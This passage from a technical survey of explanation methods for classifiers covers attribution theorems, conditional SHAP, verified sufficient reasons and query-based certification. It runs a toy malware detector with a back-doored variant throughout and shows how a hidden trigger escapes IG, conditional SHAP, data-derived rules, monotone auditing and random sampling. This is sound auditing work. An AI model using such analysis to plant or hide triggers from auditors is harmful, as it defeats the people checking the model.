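The proof builds models like those in the table by fixing the desired behaviour within δ of the input and extending it outwards with straight lines. Linearity reduces the feature's attribution to that of a one-variable function, and completeness makes this equal to the function's value at the input minus its average over the baseline. Changing the slope of a line changes that average but not the behaviour within δ of the input, so the attribution can take any value. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same attribution. A decision rule that uses only the attribution must treat them identically, so making it more likely to be right about one makes it equally less likely to be right about the other.

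The theorem covers IG and the usual form of SHAP, which fills in missing features from background data. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP, which fills them in differently, but leave the proof to future work. The theorem assumes continuous features. They say the argument extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but it does not cover permissions that are only present or absent. A version of the problem still occurs in the toy detector, where IG gives the flagged app the same list under F and under the back-doored G, although removing x4 changes the verdict only under G.

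### Replies to the theorem

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may produce only well-behaved models, for which attributions are more informative. For a linear model, for example, they reveal its behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and, for 20 test examples, varied features by up to 10 per cent of their range in each direction. They checked whether the attributions indicated which direction raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

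They also prove an average-case result for the models f(x) = axⁿ − x at the input x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For baselines where the average of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution and the slope at the input have opposite signs between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. The proof also assumes that the average of x is zero, a condition missing from the stated result.

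Another way to avoid the problem is to ask a narrower question. If the user asks only about sufficiently small changes, the gradient gives the right answer for every model that has one at the input, while complete and linear methods can still fail. For the app flagged by the toy detector, the gradient's ten zeros are useless for dividing up the score, but they correctly show that a tiny change to any feature would leave the score at 1.

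Users can also skip attribution and query the model at the changed inputs they care about. If there is a limit on how fast the output can change, enough queries will detect sensitivity to a feature with any desired probability. For ten features and changes of 5 per cent, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries detect an output change of more than 1 per cent over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. The proof against complete and linear attributions still holds under this limit, because it also works with gently sloping lines.

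### Credit for features the model ignores

Conditional SHAP has a different problem, which Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, analyse. The usual form, interventional SHAP, computes v(S) by filling in the missing features from background inputs, even if the combination never occurs in practice. Conditional SHAP instead averages the model's output over real inputs that share the values of the features in S:

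v(S) = E[f(X) | X agrees with x on S].

This avoids impossible inputs, but it can give one feature credit for another's effect. Suppose m features always carry the same information and the model uses only one of them. Knowing any one of the m reveals the prediction, and learning the rest adds nothing, so whichever comes first in an ordering gets all the credit. Each comes first in 1/m of the orderings, so each gets 1/m of the credit, including the m − 1 features that the model ignores.

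Suppose m = 4 and a fifth of the apps in the data contain a software library that requests x1, x3, x4 and x5. The other apps have none of these four features, no app has x2, and the remaining features are unrelated. The toy detector's average score is then 0.2. An app with the library scores 1, so its attributions must sum to 0.8.

| Feature | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
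| x1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| x4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| x5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The other six | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The detector does not use x3, x4 or x5, yet conditional SHAP gives them three quarters of the credit. If the library requested only x1, conditional SHAP would give x1 the full 0.8. The detector and the sum would be the same in both cases.

The features do not have to be exact duplicates. Mohseni and colleagues show that if the model uses B and ignores R, conditional SHAP gives R

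½ · (E[f | R = r] − E[f]),

where r is the value of R in the explained input. This can have either sign. Suppose the detector flags half of all apps, again because of x1 alone, and x3 is the only feature related to x1. In one dataset, 80 per cent of apps with x3 also have x1. An app with both then gets ½ · (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15 for x3 and 0.35 for x1. In another dataset, the share is 20 per cent, and the same app gets −0.15 for x3 and 0.65 for x1. Both lists sum to 0.5. An analyst would read x3 as evidence of malware in the first case and evidence against it in the second, although the detector never uses it.

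Interventional SHAP gives x3 zero in both cases. Mohseni and colleagues object that it queries the detector on files that could not exist, where the detector's answers may be meaningless. The objection is serious if the aim is to learn how malware behaves, but an audit of a detector against an attacker has to cover unusual combinations. The back door in G needs an app with x3 but without x4, and no app in the library example has that combination. Conditional SHAP would therefore give the same attributions for F and G, while interventional SHAP would query the combination and expose the back door.

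Mohseni and colleagues tested the 1/m prediction on EMBER-2018, a dataset of features from Windows programs, by adding exact copies of features and measuring how much attribution the originals lost. For a detector built with the decision-tree software LightGBM, adding one copy of each of 20 features reduced the originals' total attribution from 4.08 to 2.061. This 49.5 per cent loss is close to the 50 per cent predicted for m = 2. The copies received 2.262.

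The agreement held only for smaller numbers of copies. As the number rose to 100, the predicted loss approached 100 per cent, but the measured loss stayed between 40 and 50 per cent. With XGBoost, another program of the same kind, the average loss was 37.9 per cent and the median 28.9. Some groups of features lost more than 80 per cent and a few gained. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that the trees used only a few of the copies. If so, the experiment is a weaker test of their theory, which concerns features the model ignores. A model whose trees split on a copy does use that copy, so it is correct to give the copy credit. The experiment does show that duplicate features can make an important signal look half as important while accuracy stays the same.

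### Rankings that change after retraining

Correlated features can also make attributions change when a developer retrains a model. Suppose x1 and x2 always occur together in the training data. One training run could produce the detector f(x) = x1 and another f(x) = x2. The two detectors agree on every app in the data, but for the flagged app, IG assigns 1 to x1 and 0 to x2 with the first detector, and the reverse with the second. Both lists are right about their own detector and have the correct sum, but a report on which permission matters more would depend on the random seed.

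Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features by overall importance can avoid this conflict. They define three requirements:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

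"Complete" here has none of the four senses defined earlier, and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads note that it is unrelated to SHAP's sum. The proof is short. Suppose training can produce one model in which j has the larger attribution and another in which k does. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, say j above k. Stability requires the same order for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to the second. The researchers checked the argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

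The proof of the conflict depends on the two models disagreeing. The paper's title attributes the conflict to collinearity, meaning strong correlation between features, but correlation does not always make models disagree. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order of importance in 48 per cent of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2 per cent. Some of the measured instability also came from using different training and test data for each model. When Caraker and colleagues held the data fixed, the number of pairs that swapped in more than 10 per cent of comparisons fell from 162 to 102, out of 435.

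Their solution gives up completeness in their sense. They train many models, average the attributions and report a tie where the averages are too close to separate. In simulations, averaging over 25 models reduced swaps between correlated features to below 1 per cent. For the two tumour measurements, the swap rate was still 29.8 per cent with 25 models. It reportedly fell to zero with 50, but this is weak evidence because the experiment had only 50 models, so every average used the same ones and could not vary. By their formula, it would take about 120 models to reduce the rate for this pair to 5 per cent.

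Averaging also shifts the explanation from a particular model to what the training procedure tends to produce. This helps a developer choose features, but an analyst who wants to know why the deployed detector flagged an app needs that detector's attribution, even if the next version would give a different one.

IG and SHAP are both complete and linear, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is about how little a user can infer from them. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

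### Evidence for the wrong class

Most tests of an explanation cover only the class that the model predicted. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) argue in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* that researchers should also test how well a method explains the other classes. A saliency map ranks the pixels of an image by importance, and the usual test keeps the top pixels, greys out the rest and checks whether the prediction stays the same. But the shape of the grey area can also influence the network. In one case, a network was at least 99 per cent confident that an image showed a bird and gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. A mask optimised for "frog" raised the average probability of that class to about 0.71.

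Gupta and colleagues apply Kulesza and colleagues' two logical terms, completeness and soundness, to classes. A method should be able to support the classes to which the model gives a high probability (completeness) and unable to support the others (soundness). Let p be the model's probability for a class on the full image, and let q be the insertion score of the map for that class, calculated with grey pixels instead of black ones. The map is α-complete if q ≥ α · p and β-sound if q ≤ p/β, where values near 1 are best. They point out that this kind of completeness differs from the rule about sums.

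The model gave one photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". A lightly smoothed version of the method gave scores of 0.70 and 0.29. Its completeness was perfect, but its soundness for "desktop computer" was only 0.13/0.29, or about 0.44, because its score was more than twice the model's probability. Heavier smoothing gave scores of 0.65 and 0.15, which slightly reduced completeness and roughly doubled the soundness for "desktop computer".

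The same pattern held on 1,000 images from ten ImageNet classes. With heavy smoothing and coarse masks, the method averaged 0.84 for both completeness and soundness, using the worst class for each image. Lighter smoothing raised completeness to 0.87 but lowered soundness to 0.65. Researchers had defended smoothing mainly because it makes maps look natural to people. These results give a reason for smoothing that does not depend on appearance.

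A correct sum does not ensure soundness. When IG is applied to the class "let through" for the flagged app, using the score 1 − F(x), it gives −0.5 to each permission and 0 to the other features. The sum is −1, as additive completeness requires. The eight unused features rank highest because 0 is greater than −0.5. Restoring the features in that order gives eight copies that the detector lets through, followed by two that it flags, so the insertion score is 0.8 for a class with a probability of 0. With the small threshold that Gupta and colleagues use to avoid dividing zero by a positive number, soundness is about 0.001.

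The attributions are reasonable here because the permissions count against letting the app through and nothing else matters. The test fails them because it uses only their order and treats the top features as supporting evidence even when their attributions are zero. It can also give a high score to a method that returns the same explanation for every class. If IG returned its list for "flag" for both classes, the permissions would come first, the detector would flag every copy, and soundness would be perfect. Gupta and colleagues found a published method that returns the mask for the top class whichever class is being explained. Its soundness was 0.84, equal to that of their own method.

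## Explanations proved for every input

A sufficient reason is a set of the input's feature values such that every input sharing those values gets the same prediction. It therefore covers many inputs, while a correct sum describes one input and one baseline. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) dates this line of work to 2018 and 2019. Some researchers called such explanations prime implicants, a term from Boolean logic. Others gave an equivalent description and called them abductive explanations, after abduction, the search for a hypothesis that would account for an observation.

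### Sufficiency and minimality

The set of all features is always sufficient, because only the input itself has all the same values. Smaller sufficient sets are more informative. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and cardinally minimal, or smallest, if no sufficient set has fewer features. Suppose a detector flags any app that has x1, or that has both x2 and x3. For an app with all three, {x1} and {x2, x3} are both subset-minimal, but only {x1} is smallest.

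In the running example, {x1 = 1} is sufficient for the flagged app. The score is 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), and when x1 = 1 the ReLU receives −x2, which is never positive, so the score is 1 whatever the other nine features are. Likewise, {x2 = 1} is sufficient. For the clean app, the absence of one permission is not sufficient, because the other could be present, so the only minimal sufficient reason is {x1 = 0, x2 = 0}. Most attribution methods returned ten zeros for this app, but an analyst can learn from the sufficient reason that the detector let it through because both permissions are absent.

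The empty set is sufficient only if the model gives every input the same prediction. A detector that flags some apps and not others therefore has a non-empty reason for every prediction. Sufficient reasons have coverage completeness as well as universal validity, if the search for them finishes. Additive completeness does not apply, because a reason contains no amounts to add.

Sufficient reasons also reveal the back door in G, which clears any app that has x3 but lacks x4. Under G, {x1 = 1} is no longer sufficient for the flagged app, and the minimal reasons become {x1 = 1, x4 = 1} and {x2 = 1, x4 = 1}. For an app with both permissions that uses the back door, the only minimal reason is the trigger itself, {x3 = 1, x4 = 0}. IG's explanation of the flagged app did not reveal the back door.

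One input can have many minimal reasons. If a detector flags apps with at least five of ten suspicious features, an app with all ten has 252 of them, one for each choice of five. An analyst who sees only one reason may misread it. Suppose a detector flags any app with x1 or x2, and an app has both. {x1 = 1} is a valid reason for the flag, but a developer who removes x1 will find that the detector still flags the app because of x2. To learn what would have to change, the developer needs what Marques-Silva calls a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features that can alter the prediction if they change, which here is {x1, x2}. A contrastive set must include at least one feature from every sufficient reason, since any reason left intact would keep the prediction the same.

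### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find a subset-minimal reason is to start with all the features and discard those that are not needed. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, and ask a verifier whether any setting of the freed features changes the class.
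3. If no setting does, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature. The features that are still fixed at the end form the reason.

On the flagged app, the algorithm first frees x1. Since x2 = 1 guarantees a score of 1, x1 stays free. When the algorithm also frees x2, the verifier finds the counterexample x1 = x2 = 0, so the algorithm fixes x2 again. Freeing x3 to x10 never changes the class. After ten questions, the result is {x2 = 1}. If the algorithm had started with x2, the result would have been {x1 = 1}. On the clean app, freeing x1 or x2 could cause a flag, so both stay fixed whatever the order.

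The algorithm needs only one pass over the features. If freeing a feature allows a counterexample, the algorithm fixes that feature again. Later steps only free more features, so the same counterexample would still exist on a retest. The result is therefore subset-minimal, but it may not be the smallest reason. For the detector that flags x1, or x2 together with x3, an algorithm that starts with x1 frees it and ends with {x2, x3}, although {x1} alone would be enough.

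### What a verifier does

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a range for each feature and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input within those ranges. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of each neuron one layer at a time. To check {x1 = 1} for the flagged app, the verifier sets x1 to 1 and lets the other features vary from 0 to 1:

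z = 1 − x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 0]

h = ReLU(z) lies in [0, 0]

F = 1 − h lies in [1, 1]

These three lines use the network's weights and biases to prove that the score is 1 for all 512 apps with x1, and for every fractional input as well. Someone who could only query the detector would have to try all 512 apps to be certain. With 30 free yes-or-no features, they would have to try over a billion combinations. With continuous features, no finite number of queries could prove the result without further assumptions about the model, although queries can support weaker, probabilistic guarantees.

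Intervals can be too wide to prove a true statement. The stricter detector, which requires both permissions, computes x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). If an app lacks the second permission (x2 = 0), the score is 0 for every value of x1. But interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of x1 and the ReLU, both [0, 1], and not the fact that they rise together. It therefore places the score between −1 and 1. Since a score of 1 would mean a flag, the verifier cannot rule out a flag.

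Modern verifiers get around this with branch and bound. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the method in detail. The verifier chooses a ReLU and considers two cases, split by the sign of its input. If the input, x1 − x2, is at least 0, the ReLU returns it unchanged and the score simplifies to x1 − (x1 − x2) = x2, which is 0. The other case would require x1 to be less than 0, which is impossible, so the proof is complete. Throughout, the verifier also looks for a counterexample, and finding one would end the process immediately.

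Each split can double the number of cases, so software usually imposes a time limit and reports "unknown" when it expires. The deletion algorithm then fixes the feature again. The resulting reason is still sufficient, but it may include unnecessary features. In a nine-feature example from De Palma and colleagues, the verifier found a counterexample for one feature and ran out of time on two others. The explanation contained all three, but only one was known to be necessary. The proof also depends on the verifier's accuracy, and Bassan and colleagues note that even verifiers designed to settle every question often have numerical tolerances.

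### Exact checks of LIME, SHAP and Anchor

Exact reasoning can also test explanations from other methods. Given a list of features from LIME or Anchor, a logical reasoner can search for an input that has the same values for those features but gets a different prediction. In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues ran this test on models with 50 boosted decision trees per class, using every unique input in five datasets. The table gives the percentage of explanations that were insufficient.

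| Dataset | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Lending (loans) | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Recidivism (reoffending) | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German (credit) | 85.3% | 99.7% |

Anchor was designed to improve on LIME but did worse on four of the five datasets. However, the test is stricter than the condition Anchor's search enforces. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on anchors, defines a rule's precision as the expected share of inputs meeting its conditions that get the same prediction, under a chosen distribution, and estimates this share by sampling. A rule with 99 per cent precision fails the exact test, as does one with 50 per cent.

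An analyst would therefore also want to know how often each rule fails. Narodytska and colleagues examined this in 2019 with model counting, which counts the inputs that satisfy a logical formula. According to *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), they found a significant likelihood of a wrong prediction. The 2023 paper also defends the exact test, arguing that anchors are supposed to make changes to the other features irrelevant.

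For some simple models, software can list the sufficient reasons for a prediction one by one, which provides another way to check heuristic explanations. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) counted how often each feature appeared in these reasons. Anchor's explanations usually overlapped with the most common features, but in more than 2,000 instances they had none in common. Exact reasoning was also faster on these models than Anchor, which took an average of 1.55 seconds per explanation, and SHAP, which took 99.58.

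Sampling can fail even when a model's structure is simple. Bassan and colleagues studied neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each read one feature. They ran the search for a reason with 1,000 evenly spaced samples in place of each verifier query, then checked the results with a verifier. Only 31 per cent of the explanations were sufficient on one credit dataset, and 25 per cent on another. The sampled explanations were also shorter, averaging 2.7 and 3.0 features compared with 3.8 and 5.6 for the proved ones, so choosing by length alone would have favoured explanations that were mostly insufficient.

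### Inputs that cannot occur

"Every input" includes combinations of features that no real app could have, and a counterexample with such a combination may not matter in practice. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) addresses this by extracting rules about how features occur together and ignoring inputs that break them. Some explanations that had failed the exact test then passed. With these rules, the share of correct explanations was mostly above 80 per cent for SHAP, 60 per cent for Anchor and 40 per cent for LIME. The vast majority of the correct explanations still contained unnecessary features.

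The guarantee is then only as reliable as the rules. No working app can break a rule that the operating system enforces, but an attacker can write an app that breaks a rule based only on past data. Suppose no app in the data has x3 without x4, and the analyst adds this as a rule. The rule excludes exactly the inputs that use the back door in detector G, so {x1 = 1} becomes a sufficient reason for the flagged app again, and x4 disappears from the explanation.

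### The cost of checking and minimising

A single counterexample shows that a reason is insufficient, but there may be no short proof that a reason is sufficient. For neural networks, checking sufficiency is coNP-hard, and every known method can require a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Finding a smallest reason is harder still, because it involves deciding whether there exists a small set of features that works for all settings of the others. This combination of "there exists" and "for all" puts the problem in a higher complexity class, Σ2P. The deletion algorithm avoids this harder problem by accepting any subset-minimal reason, so it needs only one sufficiency check per feature.

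*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews the results for decision trees and neural networks, and *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyses additive models. In the table, "polynomial" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Model | Checking a reason | Finding a smallest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, yes-or-no features | Polynomial | Polynomial |
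| Decision tree | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Neural additive model, few possible values per feature | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Neural additive model, continuous features | coNP-hard | coNP-hard |
| General neural network | coNP-hard | Σ2P-hard |

The smallest reason for a decision tree's prediction can be hard to find, even though people usually consider decision trees easy to interpret. For additive models, software can try every value of each feature if the features have only a few possible values, but not if a feature is continuous.

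Marques-Silva warns against using these classifications to predict running time, because they describe the worst case and modern logical solvers often handle large practical problems that are intractable in theory. For neural networks, however, measured running times also rise steeply.

### Larger networks and smaller claims

Most verified explanations of neural networks guarantee the prediction only while each freed feature stays within a distance ε of its original value, rather than for every possible value. De Palma and colleagues tested such explanations on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which each image has 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1.

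| Network | ReLUs | ε | Pixels in explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Two hidden layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Three-layer convolutional | About 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| Seven-layer convolutional | About 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The FaVeX algorithm tries to free many features at once and reuses work from one verifier query in the next. It also starts each search for a counterexample near the input that came closest to being one in the previous search. On the small networks, it was up to 16 times as fast as an earlier method based on binary search. The figures for the largest network, which its developers had trained to be easy to verify, come from only three images.

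The two convolutional networks also required a change in the definition. When the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, FaVeX marks the pixel as unknown but leaves it free during later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For the largest network, 207 of the 457 pixels had a counterexample and about 249 were unknown. Because a counterexample may also depend on changes to the unknown pixels, it is weaker evidence that a particular pixel is necessary. Without the changed definition, explaining a prediction of the largest network took four hours per digit and seven hours per photograph on another dataset, and the verifier found no counterexamples.

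A reader learns very little from an explanation that covers more than half of an image. Bassan, Huang and Katz report that critics often object to sufficient reasons because absolute guarantees can make them excessively large, and that some researchers therefore accept a small probability of error. The order in which the algorithm frees features also affects the size. For a network with 20 ReLUs that classifies traffic signs, explanations averaged 737 features with one ordering and 352 with another.

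The distance limit makes verification easier but considerably weakens the claim. With ε = 0.25, the suspicious features of the flagged app can fall only to 0.75 each, so the toy detector's score remains 1. Those of the clean app can rise only to 0.25 each, which gives a score of 0.5, too low for a flag. No change within the limit affects either verdict, so the minimal reason for each app is the empty set, and coverage completeness is lost. An attacker can add or remove a whole permission, which is a larger change than the limit allows.

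This also happens with real data. With ε = 0.1, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) reported an average explanation size of 1.6 per cent of the features for a breast cancer dataset. The usual version of this dataset has 30 features, so the average is about half a feature, and at least half of the explanations must have been empty. An empty explanation here proves that no small change can alter the prediction, but it does not identify the features behind the prediction.

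Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, narrow the claim differently, by considering one dangerous mistake at a time, such as classifying a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign. Their method, ViTaX, ranks the features by how strongly they affect the dangerous class's score, then finds the longest list from the top of the ranking that can vary within ε without that class overtaking the correct one. ViTaX took 12 seconds per explanation on handwritten digits and 47 on traffic signs, whereas VeriX, which looks for sufficient reasons within a distance limit, took 700 and 1,536.

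A sufficient reason keeps the listed features fixed and lets the others vary, while ViTaX does the reverse. ViTaX's proof also allows the prediction to change to a third class. Wang and colleagues count their shorter lists as an advantage, with 121 features against 472 for digits. But a longer list from ViTaX proves resistance to more changes, so the lengths are not comparable.

### Networks built for explanation

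Another way to reduce the cost is to choose a model that is easier to verify. A neural additive model computes

f(x) = b + f1(x1) + … + fn(xn),

where each fi is a small network and the verdict depends on whether the total is at least zero. Because the features do not interact, the verifier can calculate separately how far each one could push the total towards the boundary. The features with the least influence can then go free until any further one might change the verdict.

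The toy detector's verdict has this form if each feature is 0 or 1, since it flags an app when x1 + x2 − 1 is at least zero. For the flagged app, the total is 1, and freeing x3 to x10 cannot lower it. Freeing one of the two permissions, x1 or x2, can lower the total only to 0, but freeing both can lower it to −1. One permission must therefore stay fixed, so the smallest reason has one feature.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues sort the features and then find the cut-off by binary search, so the number of queries to the full model grows only logarithmically with the number of features. On breast cancer data, the smallest reasons averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds to find. The deletion algorithm, with features in their listed order, produced reasons averaging 16.6 features in 635 seconds. On a home-loan dataset, the smallest reasons again had far fewer features (5.6 against 15.6), but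 they took 318 seconds instead of 146.

Additive models cannot represent interactions, such as two permissions that are suspicious only together. Refaeli and colleagues allow networks that read several features at once, and prove that finding a smallest reason then becomes Σ2P-hard, even if each network reads only a small, fixed number of features. One of their two workarounds is to keep the interacting features in small separate groups, which the algorithm can treat as single units. On each of nine datasets, this gave smaller explanations on average than the deletion algorithm. For German credit data, the explanations contained 31 per cent of the features instead of 66, and took about 3.5 minutes to compute instead of 51.

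The other solution requires more than ordinary sufficiency, because it allows a shared feature to take a different value in each component network. In one of the paper's examples, two components share x2. If x2 is 0, they contribute −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so leaving x2 free is safe. But if the first component could use x2 = 0 while the second used x2 = 1, the total would be −4, so the stricter test would reject an explanation that leaves x2 free. Any explanation that passes the stricter test is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. This approach gave the smallest average explanation size on only four of the nine datasets.

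### Proved bounds on Shapley values

Verifiers can also prove that attributions are numerically correct. Calculating exact Shapley values for neural networks is #P-hard, which theorists consider even harder than NP-hard, and most software relies on sampling. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan et al., 2026) instead divides the sets of features into groups and uses bound propagation to find the lowest and highest contribution a feature could make within each group. It multiplies these bounds by the group's total Shapley weight and adds up the results, which gives a range that must contain the true value. If the range is too wide, it splits the groups further.

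Suppose the method calculates the attribution of x1 for the flagged app. Adding x1 to a set of features raises the score by between 0 and 1, so the attribution must lie in that range. The method then separates the sets that contain x2 from those that do not. Adding x1 raises the score by exactly 0 when x2 is present and by exactly 1 when it is absent. Each group has a total weight of 0.5, so the method obtains the attribution, 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, with one split instead of a calculation over 512 sets.

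A handwritten digit divided into 64 patches has 2⁶⁴ sets of patches, but Verified SHAP found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds because the network's output was the same for many of the sets. On tabular data, ordinary enumeration was faster for up to about a million sets (2²⁰) but ran out of memory beyond that, while Verified SHAP obtained exact values for up to 2²⁵ sets, in 316 seconds. For a dataset with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to prove bounds within 10 per cent of the network's output on either side. It could not find tight bounds for three other datasets with fewer features, so the number of features alone does not determine the difficulty.

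These proofs remove sampling error but do not change what a Shapley value means, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies. For the clean app, bound propagation immediately shows that every set of features gives a score of 0. An analyst can then be sure that the ten zeros are correct, but still needs the sufficient reason, {x1 = 0, x2 = 0}, to learn why the detector let the app through.

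## What queries alone can guarantee

A verifier reads a network's weights to prove that a sufficient reason has no exceptions. An auditor who can only query the model has a finite list of inputs and outputs, and many models may fit that list.

Suppose an auditor queries 1,023 of the toy detector's 1,024 possible apps and finds that it flags every app with x1. The one remaining app also has x1. Another detector could give the same 1,023 answers but not flag the last app, so the auditor can't tell from the answers which detector they queried. Certainty about an unrestricted model with n yes-or-no features therefore takes all 2ⁿ queries. With 30 features, that is about 1.07 billion queries, or twelve days at a thousand per second. With 60 features, it would take more than 36 million years at the same rate. Disproving a claim can take just one query if the auditor happens to choose a counterexample.

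### Assumptions that reduce the number

An auditor who knows something about the model in advance may need far fewer queries. In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) consider models in which every prediction has a sufficient reason with at most k features. The toy detector is an example, with k equal to 2. Another is a decision tree that tests at most k features on any path, since the results of those tests fix the prediction. The number of queries needed to find such a reason grows roughly as 2ᵏ, and only slowly with n.

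Monotonicity, which means that raising a feature never lowers the prediction, helps even more. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that finds a minimal sufficient reason with two queries per feature. The algorithm keeps a low copy and a high copy of the input. To test whether a feature can vary freely, it sets the feature to its minimum in the low copy and its maximum in the high copy. If the model makes the same prediction for both copies, monotonicity guarantees that prediction for everything in between, and the feature stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm restores the original value in both copies.

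One example is a formula for student grades. The final score is either the mark for an optional project or a weighted average of the quiz (30 per cent), exam (60 per cent) and homework (10 per cent), whichever is higher. A student with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project gets an A.

| Mark freed | Grade of low copy | Grade of high copy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | C | A | Keep fixed |
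| Exam | E | A | Keep fixed |
| Homework | A | A | Leave free |
| Project | A | A | Leave free |

Eight queries prove that scoring 10 in both the quiz and the exam guarantees an A, although the other two marks can take infinitely many values.

The toy detector is also monotone, and for the flagged app the algorithm returns {x2 = 1} after 20 queries, compared with 512 if the auditor could not assume monotonicity. But the algorithm also returns {x2 = 1} for the back-doored detector G, where it is wrong. G is not monotone, because adding x3 can remove a flag. Neither copy ever has x3 without x4, so the algorithm never tests the trigger. The auditor cannot establish that a model is monotone from queries alone, for the same reason that queries cannot establish any other property of every input. That knowledge has to come from another source, such as a training method that enforces monotonicity.

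With many features, even two queries per feature may be too many. If a single feature is enough for a flag, an auditor can delete half of the features at once. One of the halves must still produce a flag, and repeating this on that half will find the feature among 1,000 in about ten rounds. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) achieves a similar saving for monotone yes-or-no models in general. If every prediction of such a model can be explained by C of its n features, the algorithm finds a reason of size C with a number of queries proportional to C · log n, the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor. Finding the smallest reason for a particular input can still require on the order of "n choose C" queries, or about 75 million for n = 100 and C = 5.

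### A bound on the rate of exceptions

Without such assumptions, an auditor can still estimate how often a claim fails. Suppose the claim is that x1 = 1 guarantees a flag. The auditor draws N random apps with x1, and the detector flags all of them. If the true rate of exceptions were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

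The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the exception rate is below about 3/N. With 500 clean samples, the rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent.

| Exception rate to rule out | Clean samples for 95% confidence | Clean samples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | About 3.0 million | About 4.6 million |

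These numbers do not depend on how many features the model has, so the method is practical for large models. But the bound applies only to inputs drawn from the distribution the auditor sampled. With 30 features, there are about 537 million possible apps with x1, and an exception rate of 0.6 per cent would allow 3.2 million exceptions. An attacker needs only one of them and does not choose at random. If the auditor samples real apps instead, no number of samples will reveal a trigger that no existing app contains.

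### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, apply this kind of reasoning to if-then rules. Their method takes a model, an input and a distribution of perturbations, and looks for a rule that the input satisfies. It certifies the precision of the rule A (the share of matching copies with the same prediction as the input) in the form

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted risk of error and Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. Among rules that pass, they prefer the one with the highest coverage, which here means the probability that a perturbed copy satisfies the rule.

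The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. To choose the next condition, it samples copies for each candidate rule and uses most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps sampling the best candidate until the samples show with high confidence whether its precision is above or below τ.

For the clean app, suppose each feature of a copy is present with probability one half. The empty rule has a precision of 0.25, because a quarter of copies lack both permissions. Adding x1 = 0 raises the precision to 0.5, and adding x2 = 0 raises it to 1. The resulting rule is the sufficient reason that a verifier would find. But for tabular data, the method draws its copies from a dataset, which could be mostly benign, like Drebin (95.7 per cent). If a detector lets 95.7 per cent of copies through, the empty rule already has a precision above 0.95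 for any app the detector lets through, and it has the highest possible coverage. By definition, the best anchor then has no conditions, so Anchors lacks coverage completeness.

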